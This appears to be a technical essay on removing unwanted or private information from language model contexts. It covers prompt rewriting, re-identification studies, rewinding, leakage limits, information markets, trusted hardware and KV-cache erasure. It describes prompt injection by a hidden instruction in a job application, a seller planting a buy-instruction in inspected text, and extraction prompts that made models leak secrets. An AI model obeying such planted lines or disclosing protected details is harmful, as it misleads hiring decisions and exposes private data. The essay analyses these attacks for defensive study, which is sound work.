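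These averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can drag down. A plain average of the same scores falls by 29% rather than 38% for Gemini, and by 45% rather than 81% for the small DeepSeek model. These drops are still large. On a fairness test that measures whether models answer from social stereotypes, Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with a hard negative, but only to 90.0 with a random document. Models also wrote longer reasoning and were right less often as distractors became more similar to the question.

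Plainly unrelated text did much less harm in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026), which tested sixteen open-weight models on a four-step chain of if-then rules mixed with up to 128 unrelated rules. Nine models never fell below 95% accuracy, and six of the other seven did so only with 64 or 128 extra rules. The items in the rules were named with random strings, so the extra rules resembled the chain only in form. The name and medical note in a job application are closer to hard negatives, because they concern the same person as the decision.

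### A rewriter that reads the hidden line

A model that rewrites the prompt has to read all of it, including text meant to mislead it. Lee and colleagues tried three methods in which a model refines the prompt or reorganises the context, and none helped much. The methods often left in some distractors and sometimes discarded information the task needed. They attribute this to the rewriter being a language model too, which the noise can also mislead. Training the answering model worked better. When they rewarded the small model Qwen3-4B for picking out the helpful passage as well as for answering correctly, its average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 33.4.

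The opinions in the trivia test were mild, and each ended with the user admitting they were unsure. The hidden line in the job application is a harder test, because the rewriter might drop it, copy it or obey it. Copying it passes the attack on to the assistant. Obeying it can be worse, because if the rewriter adds that the applicant meets all the criteria, the assistant reads an ordinary statement with no sign that it came from white text on a white page. Most of the unprotected screeners in Roy and colleagues' audit often obeyed such lines, and a model asked to clean a résumé could well do the same. A summary made to save space can carry an attack forward in a similar way.

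The company could allow the rewriter only to delete. Software would check that every sentence in the cleaned copy appears word for word in the original, so the rewriter could not add an endorsement, but it would still choose what to delete. Suppose it keeps a glowing reference in 90% of applications under one name and 60% under another, and the assistant says yes to an interview 70% of the time when it sees the reference and 50% when it doesn't. The chances of an interview are then 68% and 62%, although the assistant has seen neither name. It is safer to have the applications read by a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only restricted values such as a number of years.

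### What the remaining text reveals

Removing every mention of a fact from a prompt may not hide it, because the model may infer it from the remaining text. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

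Tan and colleagues then removed the lines step by step to see which ones Gemini 3 Flash relied on. With only the languages left, its score for ethnicity was still about 0.97, and without them it fell to 0.13. The clues to gender were spread across several lines, and the score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. So deleting one line can hide ethnicity in these résumés, but hiding gender takes several deletions.

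These lines also affected the models' hiring choices. Across eighteen models, résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those with markers of Malay and Indian women did worst. When each résumé competed against a version without the added lines, the average gap between the best and worst group's win rates was 6.5 percentage points, or 7.2 when the models had to explain their choices. Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped markers on purpose, so real résumés may reveal less about a candidate's ethnicity and gender.

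*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender remained strongly recoverable from German résumés after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. The clues included the words "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented). Language models wrote these résumés, so part of the pattern may come from how the models write about men and women.

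The remaining text can also identify a specific person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. They told models with web search to identify each person, and the five best configurations succeeded in 47 to 48% of cases. Wen and Li then masked the remaining named entities, such as places and organisations, in 143 interviews where at least one model had succeeded. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these. A job role, a project and a span of years can together be enough to identify someone, even without names.

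These models were told to identify people, and their targets had public profiles, so the rates would be lower for most applicants. But a clue about sex or ethnicity can affect a screener's answer even if the screener doesn't identify the applicant.

### Facts already in the weights

Rewriting the prompt changes what the model reads but not its weights, so if the cleaned text still points to a person or company the model learned about in training, the model may supply the missing fact. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15 to 28% of Wen and Li's interviewees without web search. With search available, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result had shown it, or in the same round, in 22% of interviews. It still identified 81% of those interviewees when Wen and Li turned search off.

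In anonymised text, companies are easier to recognise than most people. Details such as a drug approval or a store count can identify a company as clearly as its name. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, tickers, people, dates and price moves from company news, then asked models to pick the company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models were right in 62 to 74% of cases, but one open-weight model was right in only 32%. Guessing from how much news each company usually gets would have been right in 28%.

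A model can recognise a company without remembering what happened to its shares. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the names did not improve the forecasts of the model that recognised companies most often. The open-weight model, which barely recognised them, succeeded and failed in the same pattern as the commercial ones. Neither result rules out memory, and Dehkordi and colleagues plan to test the models on news published after the models were released. For the hiring company, the risk is greatest with applicants who have a public record, such as founders, academics and athletes.

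A search tool can also bring back what the rewrite removed. In Wen and Li's tests, once the person appeared in a search result, the model identified them 91% of the time. An instruction not to identify anyone reduced average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it. If the company wants to keep the redacted information from the model, it therefore needs to run the assistant without web search.

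Another approach is to keep facts out of the model's weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training on text in which software has replaced names with placeholders, so the model learns fewer facts about particular people and places. The software missed 10 to 13% of the names and other entities, mostly rare ones. These misses may matter little for general knowledge, but an applicant's name is likely to be rare, so the software could miss it.

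### Fixed rules and model redaction

A hidden instruction cannot change how a fixed rule works, and the rule treats the same string the same way every time. It also needs no training data, which can help with unfamiliar documents. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case where a model trained on one set of medical records found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

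But rules need many exceptions. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) describes a rule-based editor that uses fixed lists of pronouns, titles, family words and occupations. It had to exempt the word "patient" 1,576 times in one set of medical questions. It also had to work out whose mother the word "mother" referred to, and a first audit found mistakes. Still, a fixed list would catch the pronouns that GPT-4.1 left in when it wrote its own redacted prompts.

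Many systems combine the two approaches. A small trained model tags names, places and dates, and a rule replaces each one with a placeholder. In Wen and Li's 143 interviews, this changed 0.42% of the characters and lowered the average identification rate from 75% to 62%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on records of earlier attacks to mark identifying phrases, and deleting those phrases lowered the rate to 35%. This method edited six times as much text, so it is unclear how much of the larger drop came from choosing phrases better and how much from deleting more. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the rate to 34% while editing less than 1% of the text, but this is unsuitable when the answer depends on those details, as when a company assesses an applicant's work history.

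The gap was wider in Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Anonymization and Information Loss*, a study of companies' earnings calls. After a tagging program had replaced the names, dates and figures, GPT-4o-mini could still name the firm in 67% of transcripts. In a second method, a model masked the text, tested whether a model could identify the firm or date, and paraphrased the text if it could, for up to three rounds. This left 9% of transcripts identifiable. The loop stops once the model used for testing can't identify the firm or date, so a stronger model, or one with web search, might well identify more than 9%.

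The choice of replacement also matters. In a trial of 100 queries, *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that a model could recover 1.53% of the values hidden behind visible placeholders and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) also replaces names with other names, so that a model cannot connect the text with events it remembers, but notes that this distorts the meaning somewhat. In a hiring decision, a substitute name would carry its own signals of race and gender, so using the same placeholder for every applicant is fairer, even if it hides the original slightly less well.

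### Evidence lost with the identity

Wu and colleagues also measured how much redaction weakens a model's predictions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate from each call how likely the firm was to suffer a credit downgrade within a year. All 2,488 calls in the main test took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it was unlikely to remember the outcomes. When the model read the full text, a one-standard-deviation rise in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade, compared with 4.7 points after tagging and 4.9 after paraphrasing. The estimates from redacted text added no detectable predictive information to those from the full text.

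About 40% of the loss arose because the model cited different evidence or missed a reason altogether, and the rest because it read the same passage differently. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 people can mean distress at a failing retailer but discipline at a profitable technology firm, and removing the company's name and the number makes the two sentences identical.

Wu and colleagues suggest a way to find the documents that redaction has distorted most. Let $R$ and $A$ be the scores from the raw and redacted text, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The gap for a document is $|A/\rho - R|$. Redacted scores predicted downgrades less well for documents with a large gap. The hiring company could compute the gap before knowing who turned out to be a good employee. But a large gap could also mean that redaction had removed a bias, and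 the company could not tell from the gap alone which had happened.

The application can be worked through line by line, with a few more lines filled in.

| Line in the application | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name, repeated in the email address | Delete every copy | Safe, and software can add the name to the invitation letter later |
| Hidden instruction | Delete | Safe |
| Treatment for epilepsy, March to December | Delete | Leaves ten months without work unexplained |
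| Volunteer for an epilepsy charity | Keep | Hints at the diagnosis |
| Degree, 1991 | Delete the year | The job dates still suggest the applicant's age |
| Speaks English and Tamil | Delete | Hides a sign of ethnicity, but loses a useful skill if customers speak Tamil |
| Captain of a women's football team | Change to "captain of a sports team" | Keeps the leadership and removes the plainest sign of sex |
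| Led the launch of a named product | Replace the product's name | May still identify the applicant, and hides how big the launch was |
| Three years in a similar job | Keep | The decision depends on it |

The best edits keep only as much detail as the job criteria require. If the job requires three years' experience, the rewritten prompt can say "at least three years" and leave out every date, which hides most of the signs of age. The assistant then can't rank a candidate with twenty years above one with four based on experience, so this works only if the company just needs to know who meets the minimum.

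The medical note also needs rewriting. Replacing it with "ten months of documented leave" keeps the explanation and drops the diagnosis. The company would have to use the same phrase for parental leave, caring for a relative and military service, because a phrase used only for people who had been ill would reveal the illness.

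## Rewinding a conversation, and agents that inspect a secret and forget it

Rewriting a prompt works only if someone removes the unwanted text before the deciding model reads it. Rewinding works after the model has read the text. It returns the conversation to an earlier point and discards everything after that, including the model's own replies. The hiring company could give its assistant the job description, let it assess one application, and rewind to the job description before sending the next, so that a brilliant first applicant couldn't make the second look weak by comparison.

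When a conversation is rewound, the keys and values stored for the remaining text are the same as if the conversation had stopped there, because attention is causal. The model will therefore answer any given new message with the same probabilities as if it had never read the discarded text. Deleting a passage from the middle of a context does not guarantee this.

Rewinding also removes useful text. If the applicant's name is on the first line, the assistant can only rewind past the name by discarding the whole application. The guarantee also holds only for a given new message. The person or program that writes that message may have read the removed text, which could then influence the model's answer through the message.

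### Checkpoints in a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a rewind command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent creates a checkpoint at every user prompt. The user can later pick a checkpoint and restore the conversation, the code or both. Restoring only one leaves the other as it is.

| Change made after the checkpoint | Undone by restoring code and conversation? |
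|---|---|
| Messages in the conversation | Yes |
| Edits made with the agent's own file-editing tools | Yes, except in linked files |
| Files changed by shell commands | No |
| Edits by subagents (helper agents with their own contexts) | Usually not |
| Edits the user makes in another program | Usually not |

Any of the surviving files can bring back what the rewind removed. Suppose the agent reads a confidential document, runs a shell command that writes notes to a file, and is then rewound. If it opens the notes later, the document influences it again. The same can happen if the user restores only the conversation. Anthropic notes that a function for developers instead restores files on disk but leaves the conversation intact, so the context still describes edits that no longer exist.

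Rewinding also can't unsend an email or reverse a payment the agent has made, and it doesn't affect the memory of the person who chose to rewind. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026) treats that memory as an advantage. If the agent has read five files and then tried an approach that failed, the guide recommends rewinding to just after it read the files and prompting again "with what you learned", for example by telling it which approach to skip. The agent can also write a hand-off message before the rewind, summarising what it found for use in the restored conversation. Keeping the lesson while removing the clutter is useful when fixing software, but if the aim is to remove a secret's influence, the lesson may be what needs to be removed.

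### How much a decision can carry past a reset

Choosing to rewind passes on some information, even if the user types nothing new. If they rewind only when the discarded text contained bad news, the rewind reveals that there was bad news. If they keep rewinding until the assistant says yes, the answer they keep depends on all the ones they discarded.

Information theory puts a limit on how much can get through. Suppose an agent reads a secret, returns one of $K$ possible answers, and is then reset. If answer $y$ comes up with probability $p(y)$, the answer reveals on average at most

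$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) \;\le\; \log_2 K$$

bits about the secret. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. An agent that picks one of eight answers can therefore pass on at most three bits. If it can write 100 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 1,660 bits, which is enough to copy out most short secrets.

The information that answers reveal adds up over repeated inspections. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry twenty bits, enough to distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities. Suppose an applicant's current salary is confidential, but the hiring manager may ask a fresh agent whether it is above a certain figure. The manager can start in the middle of the range and halve it with each answer. Twenty questions will find any salary under a million dollars to the dollar, even though each agent forgets the salary after one answer. Limiting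 what each answer can reveal is therefore little use without also limiting the number of questions.

$K$ must include every outcome an observer can tell apart. If the agent can also fail to answer, eight permitted answers become nine outcomes. If each answer can arrive quickly or slowly, and the timing depends on the secret, eight answers become sixteen outcomes and the limit rises to four bits.

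The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Whether the applicant has epilepsy, for example, is a single bit. An answer that is almost always the same carries little information on average, but the rare exception can reveal a lot. If an agent says no in one case out of a hundred, its answers carry 0.08 bits on average, but a no narrows the possibilities by a factor of a hundred.

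### Arrow's information paradox

An agent that reads a secret and keeps only a decision could make information easier to sell. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but once he has seen it, "he has in effect acquired it without cost", as Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Legal rights over how buyers use the information would solve the problem, but Arrow thought they could only ever be partial. Without inspecting the information, a buyer might instead pay according to what similar information has been worth in the past, which leads to poor purchases.

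Suppose half of all market reports are worth 30 dollars to a buyer, the other half are worth nothing, and each costs 20 dollars. A buyer who can't inspect the reports expects each to be worth 15 dollars on average, and refuses them all. A buyer who can read a report first has no reason to pay for it afterwards. If the buyer could send an agent that reads each report, decides whether to buy it, and forgets it if it doesn't, the agent would buy only the good half. The buyer would gain 10 dollars on each of those, and the seller would receive 20.

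This works because the report contains far more than the decision reveals, so it fails when the information for sale is about as short as the decision. If a seller offers the result of a drug trial, and the agent will buy it only if the trial succeeded, the buyer can infer from a refusal that the trial failed. Forgetting also doesn't prevent resale. As Arrow noted, buyers can copy information at little or no cost and so compete with the original seller.

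### The Information Bazaar

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market of this kind called the Information Bazaar. It sells passages from 725 research papers about language models. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with the full text of relevant passages and a price for each. Software narrows the offers to three, and a model decides whether to buy each one. The system then erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent can use what it has bought to ask follow-up questions, and its final answer draws only on purchased passages.

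The researchers selected 110 questions, each generated from a "gold" passage that answers it. They compared agents that could read the passages before buying with agents that saw only the titles of the papers and sections. When the agents could read the passages first, Llama 2 bought the gold passage and nothing else 18% more often, GPT-4 17% and GPT-3.5 5%. Part of Llama 2's gain came from making fewer unnecessary purchases, since it bought the gold passage along with others 13% less often.

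Inspection also led to better answers for the same spending. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers by Llama 2 agents and tended to prefer those written with inspection, especially when the agents had spent more. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about 50 credits (an average passage cost about 10). Two people who checked a sample of 50 judgements agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

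The agents sometimes made poor purchases. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. It stopped doing so when prompted to simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. Llama 2 was biased against low prices and tended to choose whichever passage came last. All three models are now several generations old, so newer agents may well choose better.

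The experiments tested how well agents choose, on the assumption that they forget what they reject. No buyer tried to smuggle out a rejected passage. A buyer that accepts or rejects each of three passages has eight possible decisions, so its decision can reveal at most three bits about them. But the simulated debate before the decision discusses the passages in detail, so this limit holds only if the system erases the debate too. Sellers could also cheat by hiding an instruction to buy in the text the agent inspects, like the hidden line in the job application, and resetting the agent afterwards would not return the money.

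Rahaman and colleagues also offer a proof that inspection never lowers a buyer's expected benefit, but it assumes that reading a passage can never make it less desirable, which is false when the passage turns out to be bad. A better argument for the same conclusion is that a perfectly rational buyer who has read a passage can always ignore it and decide from the title, so reading can't leave that buyer worse off on average. Real agents don't always ignore what they should, and a seller who chooses what to show can mislead even a rational agent in a particular case.

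### Missing facts and recursive inspection

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) object that an agent can read an entire offer and still misjudge it, because it lacks related facts that its own client or the seller knows. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. The event might be a supplier going bankrupt, where the buyer first learns that the supplier missed a payment and then learns that this was its bank's error.

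The value of the information to the buyer depends on how much it improves the forecast. If forecasts earn a logarithmic score, then moving from probability $p$ to probability $q$ appears to be worth

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

to a buyer who now believes $q$. The missed payment alone appears to be worth 0.31, and both facts together 0.04. A seller who knows both therefore earns more by hiding the bank's error, and inspecting the offer won't reveal the omission.

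One possible remedy is to let the inspecting agent use the market too. Before buying a claim, it could check whether anyone sells information about that claim, and send a second agent to inspect those offers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that simply repeating the Bazaar in this way can go wrong. Suppose someone can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that rice is unhealthy. A second round of offers, meant to help evaluate the first, includes the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this fact only to decide which first-round offers to buy, and then forgets it, the person never learns that boiled legumes are safe and settles for rice.

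Their recursive inspection protocol keeps everything the agent buys at every level until the final decision. The agent at the deepest level decides first and can see all the offers. Each agent then forgets the offers it didn't buy and passes the ones it bought to the level above. In the legume example, the fact about boiling reaches the person choosing the meal.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, a rational buyer would expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that forbids using unpurchased offers. The buyer may still regret some purchases. Once it knows that boiled legumes are best, for example, paying for the facts that led to that conclusion looks wasteful. The proof assumes a buyer with consistent probabilities who always maximises expected benefit. The paper describes a working server but no experiments with it. The earlier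 findings on biased shoppers suggest that language models could fall well short of this ideal buyer, and every extra level gives them another chance to make a mistake.

### Forgetting as a commitment

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) ask what changes if a player can choose to forget. They add an imaginary pill to the game. A player who takes it can no longer tell apart certain histories of the game that they could distinguish before. The player remembers taking the pill, and everyone else can see that they took it.

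To resolve Arrow's paradox, the buyer pays a third party before inspecting the information. If the buyer likes the information and keeps it, the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the buyer can get the money back only after taking the pill. Paying first therefore gives a buyer who rejects the information a reason to forget it. Schlegel and Sun show that, with suitable payoffs, neither side gains by departing from this arrangement.

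Forgetting can also benefit the person who forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a seller can sell each customer one item a day for two days. The most a customer would pay for an item is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller remembers who bought on the first day, he charges 0.3 that day. On the second day, he charges 0.6 to customers who bought and 0.3 to those who didn't. Customers foresee this, so only those who value the item at 0.6 or more buy on the first day. These 40% of customers pay 0.9 each over the two days, and another 30% pay 0.3 each on the second day, so the seller earns an average of 0.45 per customer. If the seller forgets who bought, he charges 0.5 each day. Half of the customers buy on both days, so he earns an average of 0.5 per customer.

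The shop earns more because customers no longer have to hide how much they would pay. The hiring company could benefit in the same way, since applicants might be more willing to explain a gap in their work history to an agent that will tell the manager only whether the explanation is adequate. But forgetting doesn't always help both sides. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet buyer takes a pill that erases how long the bargaining has lasted. The vendor can no longer wear the buyer down by holding out, and accepts the buyer's price.

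These results hold only if other people can verify that the information was forgotten. A customer who suspects that the shop keeps a secret list will go back to holding off. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and deleting a conversation from an ordinary computer proves little more, because the operator could have copied it first.

### What the parties have to trust

First, the parties have to trust the operator, who runs the model and could change the prompt, run more inspections than agreed, or save the secret. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that the parties agree in advance on the model, the exact prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. They also require the model to keep nothing from one run to the next. A regulator could then ask whether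 a company stores passwords safely and receive a yes or no without seeing the company's code.

Logs are easy to overlook because software often keeps them for harmless reasons. Claude Code can reopen a conversation that the user cleared earlier in the same run, and by default it keeps file snapshots for about 30 days after a session last saved one. This helps users who rewind by mistake, but a seller would want to know that the buyer's agent has no such feature, because a full transcript can remain on disk even when the model retains nothing.

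Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, designed so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) use such hardware in place of the pill. An inventor's agent and an investor's agent bargain inside it. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes the session. The investor's budget is capped and the inventor can refuse an offer, which limits the damage if either agent makes a mistake.

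The hardware itself might be breached, so Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret it can protect. They split the secret among several hardware providers so that $k$ of them would have to collude to read it. If each breach has probability $p$ of detection and each colluder then pays a penalty $C$, collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

$$\frac{k\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)}{(1-p)^k}\,C.$$

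With a 50% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, the limit is $10 million for one provider and $210 million for three. This assumes the breaches are detected independently. A flaw in a chip that all three providers use could expose the whole secret at once.

In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the protected modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not ensure that nothing remained from earlier runs, so operators might have to switch the machines off and on between uses. All these schemes also rely on the manufacturer that holds the signing keys. Attackers have sometimes inferred secrets from protected hardware by measuring its timing or its patterns of memory access.

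The agent can't check any of this itself, because everything it knows about its surroundings reaches it as text. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said the agent was not in secure hardware and 0.45 when it said it was. When a tool also reported a successful attestation, the average was 0.47, but the models reacted differently to the report: Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed much more with it, and GPT-4o much less. A report of a failed attestation cut the average to 0.09 and lowered disclosure in all ten models. None of the runs took place in secure hardware, so the prompts and reports that said otherwise were false. It would be safer for the inventor's own software to check the attestation before it gives the agent the secret.

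Finally, the parties have to trust the limit on the model's output. Secure hardware protects the secret from the operator, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating it in an answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, gave three small models documents containing sensitive details and let other parties ask questions about them. Ordinary questions revealed the details in at most 2% of answers. Prompts designed to extract the details succeeded 59 to 100% of the time, and requests to describe them or spell them out succeeded 49 to 66% of the time.

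Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if it leaked. This reduced leakage to between 1% and 5% for both kinds of attack. The true rate may be higher, because the model that checked the answers and the one that counted the leaks were both copies of Qwen3-8B and could have missed the same leaks. The check also took 8.6 seconds, compared with 2 or 3 for the answer itself. They had the model generate the same number of tokens every time so that the timing wouldn't reveal the length of an answer.

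Restricting the buyer's agent to a fixed list of answers limits leaks without relying on a second model to detect every one. If the agent can return only one of eight answers, always after the same delay, it can pass on at most three bits per inspection, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

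## Erasing a passage the model has already processed

Suppose the hiring assistant reads the medical note early in an application, then reads a long portfolio and three references. The company wants to drop the note and keep the rest, but rewinding past the note would also discard the portfolio and references. Cutting the note from the text is easy, but the keys and values already stored for the later documents would still reflect the note.

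A context containing a passage to erase has the form $C = p \oplus e \oplus s$, where $p$ is the prefix, $e$ is the span to erase, $s$ is the suffix and $\oplus$ denotes concatenation. The span can affect the answer in two ways. Later tokens, including those of the question and the answer, can attend directly to the keys and values stored for $e$. They can also attend to the keys and values stored for $s$, which the model computed with $e$ in context. Removing the entries for $e$ from the KV cache prevents only the direct effect. For example, if $e$ describes an illness and $s$ includes "returned to work in January", the entries for $s$ might already link the return to the illness.

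Cutting a span also moves the text after it to earlier positions. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key, so software can rotate the stored keys again to match their new positions. Rotating them doesn't change what the model had already computed about the content. In tests by Li and colleagues, who built the erasing method KVEraser, deleting the span's stored entries and shifting the rest could fail completely.

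### Exact erasure and its cost

Exact erasure deletes the span and recomputes every later token, so that the stored state equals one in which the span never appeared. The system can keep the states for $p$, which never depended on $e$, but it has to process all of $s$ again. Each suffix token attends to the whole prefix and to the suffix up to and including itself. The number of query–key comparisons in each attention head is therefore

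$$\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}(|p|+i) \;=\; |s|\,|p| + \tfrac{1}{2}|s|\,(|s|+1).$$

This formula does not include the length of the erased span. Suppose the prefix has 2,000 tokens, the medical note 200, and the portfolio and references 20,000.

| Operation | Tokens processed | Comparisons per head |
|---|---|---|
| Process the edited context from scratch | 22,000 | 242,011,000 |
| Exact erasure, keeping the prefix | 20,000 | 240,010,000 |
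| New states for the 200-token span only | 200 | 420,100 |
| Exact erasure with a 20,000-token prefix and a 2,000-token suffix | 2,000 | 42,001,000 |

Keeping the prefix saves less than 1% of the comparisons, because most of the text comes after the note. Exact erasure needs about 570 times as many comparisons as computing new states for the span alone. If the portfolio and references came before the note, exact erasure would need less than a fifth as many. A company that expects to erase medical notes should therefore put them near the end of the context.

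The delay may still be short. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (Mao, Mackey and Lin, 2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a single graphics card, and they took 0.8 to 0.9 seconds to process 8,192 tokens. A company can wait a few seconds for one hiring decision. The delay matters more for a service with thousands of users, or for an agent that revises a long context at every step, so shortcuts are mainly useful in those cases.

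Because of rounding, exact erasure can give a different result from a run that never included the erased passage. When Mao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, computing with a cache and computing everything at once gave different most likely next tokens in 3 of 80 cases, but the difference disappeared at higher numerical precision. Exact erasure also recomputes the model's internal states for the text after the erased passage without changing the text itself. If the model wrote some of that text after reading the passage, its words can still carry the passage's influence.

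### Conclusions stored after the source

Recomputing only the passage that changed usually fails, although it would be the shortcut that takes the least computation. Li (2026) shows why in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*. Prefill is the stage in which a model processes the prompt before it writes anything. In the paper's running example, a shop's policy allows an agent to cancel an order only if its status is pending. The model processes the whole prompt with the status set to pending. The status then changes to shipped, so the agent should now refuse to cancel the order.

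Li compared several ways of updating the cache and scored each by how much of the switch to the new decision it reproduced. A score of 0 means the model behaves as it did with the old cache, and 1 means it behaves as if it had processed the new status from the start.

| What changes in the cache | Share of the new decision recovered |
|---|---|
| The changed field only (Llama-3.1-8B) | −0.03 |
| Eight random later positions | At most 0.035 |
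| The eight most influential later positions | 0.74–0.79 |
| Everything after the field | 1.0 |

Refreshing the status alone therefore had almost no effect. While processing the later text, the model had already inferred what the old status implied, and its decision depended on the states that stored this conclusion. Li calls these states "notes", and they tend to be at punctuation marks, line breaks and similar tokens.

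The later states might have contained only copies of the old status, so Li ran a test that kept the status field the same and changed one token in the policy, which reversed the correct action. When Li copied the later states from one version of the prompt into the other, the model's decision reversed almost completely, even though the status field was identical in both. Copying only the changed token's state had no effect. In another test, copying in later states that contained the wrong conclusion made the model choose an action that contradicted the status field in its own context.

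The hiring assistant could make the same kind of error. Suppose it reads in a medical note that the applicant has epilepsy, and then reads that the job involves driving. The keys and values stored at the end of the driving requirement might already represent the conclusion that the applicant is unsuitable. Deleting the medical note's keys and values would leave that conclusion in the cache.

Li got the figure of about three quarters for eight positions by copying in states computed from the corrected prompt. A real system doesn't have those states, and computing them would make the repair unnecessary. It has to recompute the chosen positions inside the old cache instead, and Li found that the number of positions needed ranged from about 4 in an 8-billion-parameter model to more than 64 in a 4-billion-parameter one.

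Mao and colleagues compared copying states with recomputing them. Their prompts gave a subject's alias on one line and, below it, a table with a value for each alias. Changing the alias moved the right answer to a different row of the table, which stayed the same. Copying clean states into the eight most influential positions restored 92 to 97% of the shift in preference toward the new answer. Recomputing those positions restored only 1 to 21%, because a recomputed token still attends to the outdated states around it and takes in the old information again.

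### Corrections and overridden statements

A system can also leave the old text in place and append a correction. Li added a line near the end of the prompt that gave the field's new value and said that it overrode any earlier one. When Li also refreshed the field, the model chose the right action with probability 1.00. Restating the new value without mentioning the override worked about as well. But telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the safe action to 0.81.

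The edit that takes the least computation, refreshing only the changed field, can work if the model reasons before answering. When Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought, this edit fully recovered the new decision, but when it answered directly, the edit had no effect. While reasoning, the model can attend to the field again and work out what the new value implies. This takes extra computation. In one run, about a user whose account had been suspended, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the edit, compared with 249 when it had processed the new value from the start.

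A correction works for an order status because there is a new value to state, but the medical note has no new value. A correction also leaves the old text in the context, where it can continue to influence the answer.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* measures how much a statement still influences a model after it has been corrected. In one of its 200 test items, the prompt says a meeting is on Thursday, corrects this to Monday, and ends with the start of a sentence confirming the day. In the control, the first sentence says a dinner is on Thursday, so the model reads the same word but is never told that the meeting is on that day. The old statement still had an influence in eight of the nine models, where the odds of the old value against the corrected one were about 1.8 to 10 times higher than in the control. Such a model could still answer Monday most of the time, but it would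 be more likely to answer Thursday than if the mistake had never appeared.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* reports experiments that blocked attention between chosen parts of the text to find how a corrected statement still influences the answer. In six of the nine models, preventing the answer from attending to the old statement made no difference, but preventing all later tokens from attending to it removed its influence. In those models, the old value therefore reached the answer indirectly, through the states stored for later text, including the correction itself. In the other three models, blocking only the answer's attention to the old statement halved its influence or removed it. Deleting the old statement's keys and values after the later text has been processed would thus help in three models and do little in six.

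The paper's main experiments show why a correction can't repair earlier states. The sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" at first seems to mean that the man hunted the deer. By the time "ran" rules this out, the model has already computed the states for "the deer", and causal attention prevents it from revising them. The misreading makes the model more likely to use similar grammar in later sentences. Replacing the states for "the deer" with those from the same sentence with a comma after "hunted" removed almost all of this effect in the two largest models tested. Replacing the states for the end of the sentence left most of the effect in place.

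### Hiding the source or rebuilding what follows

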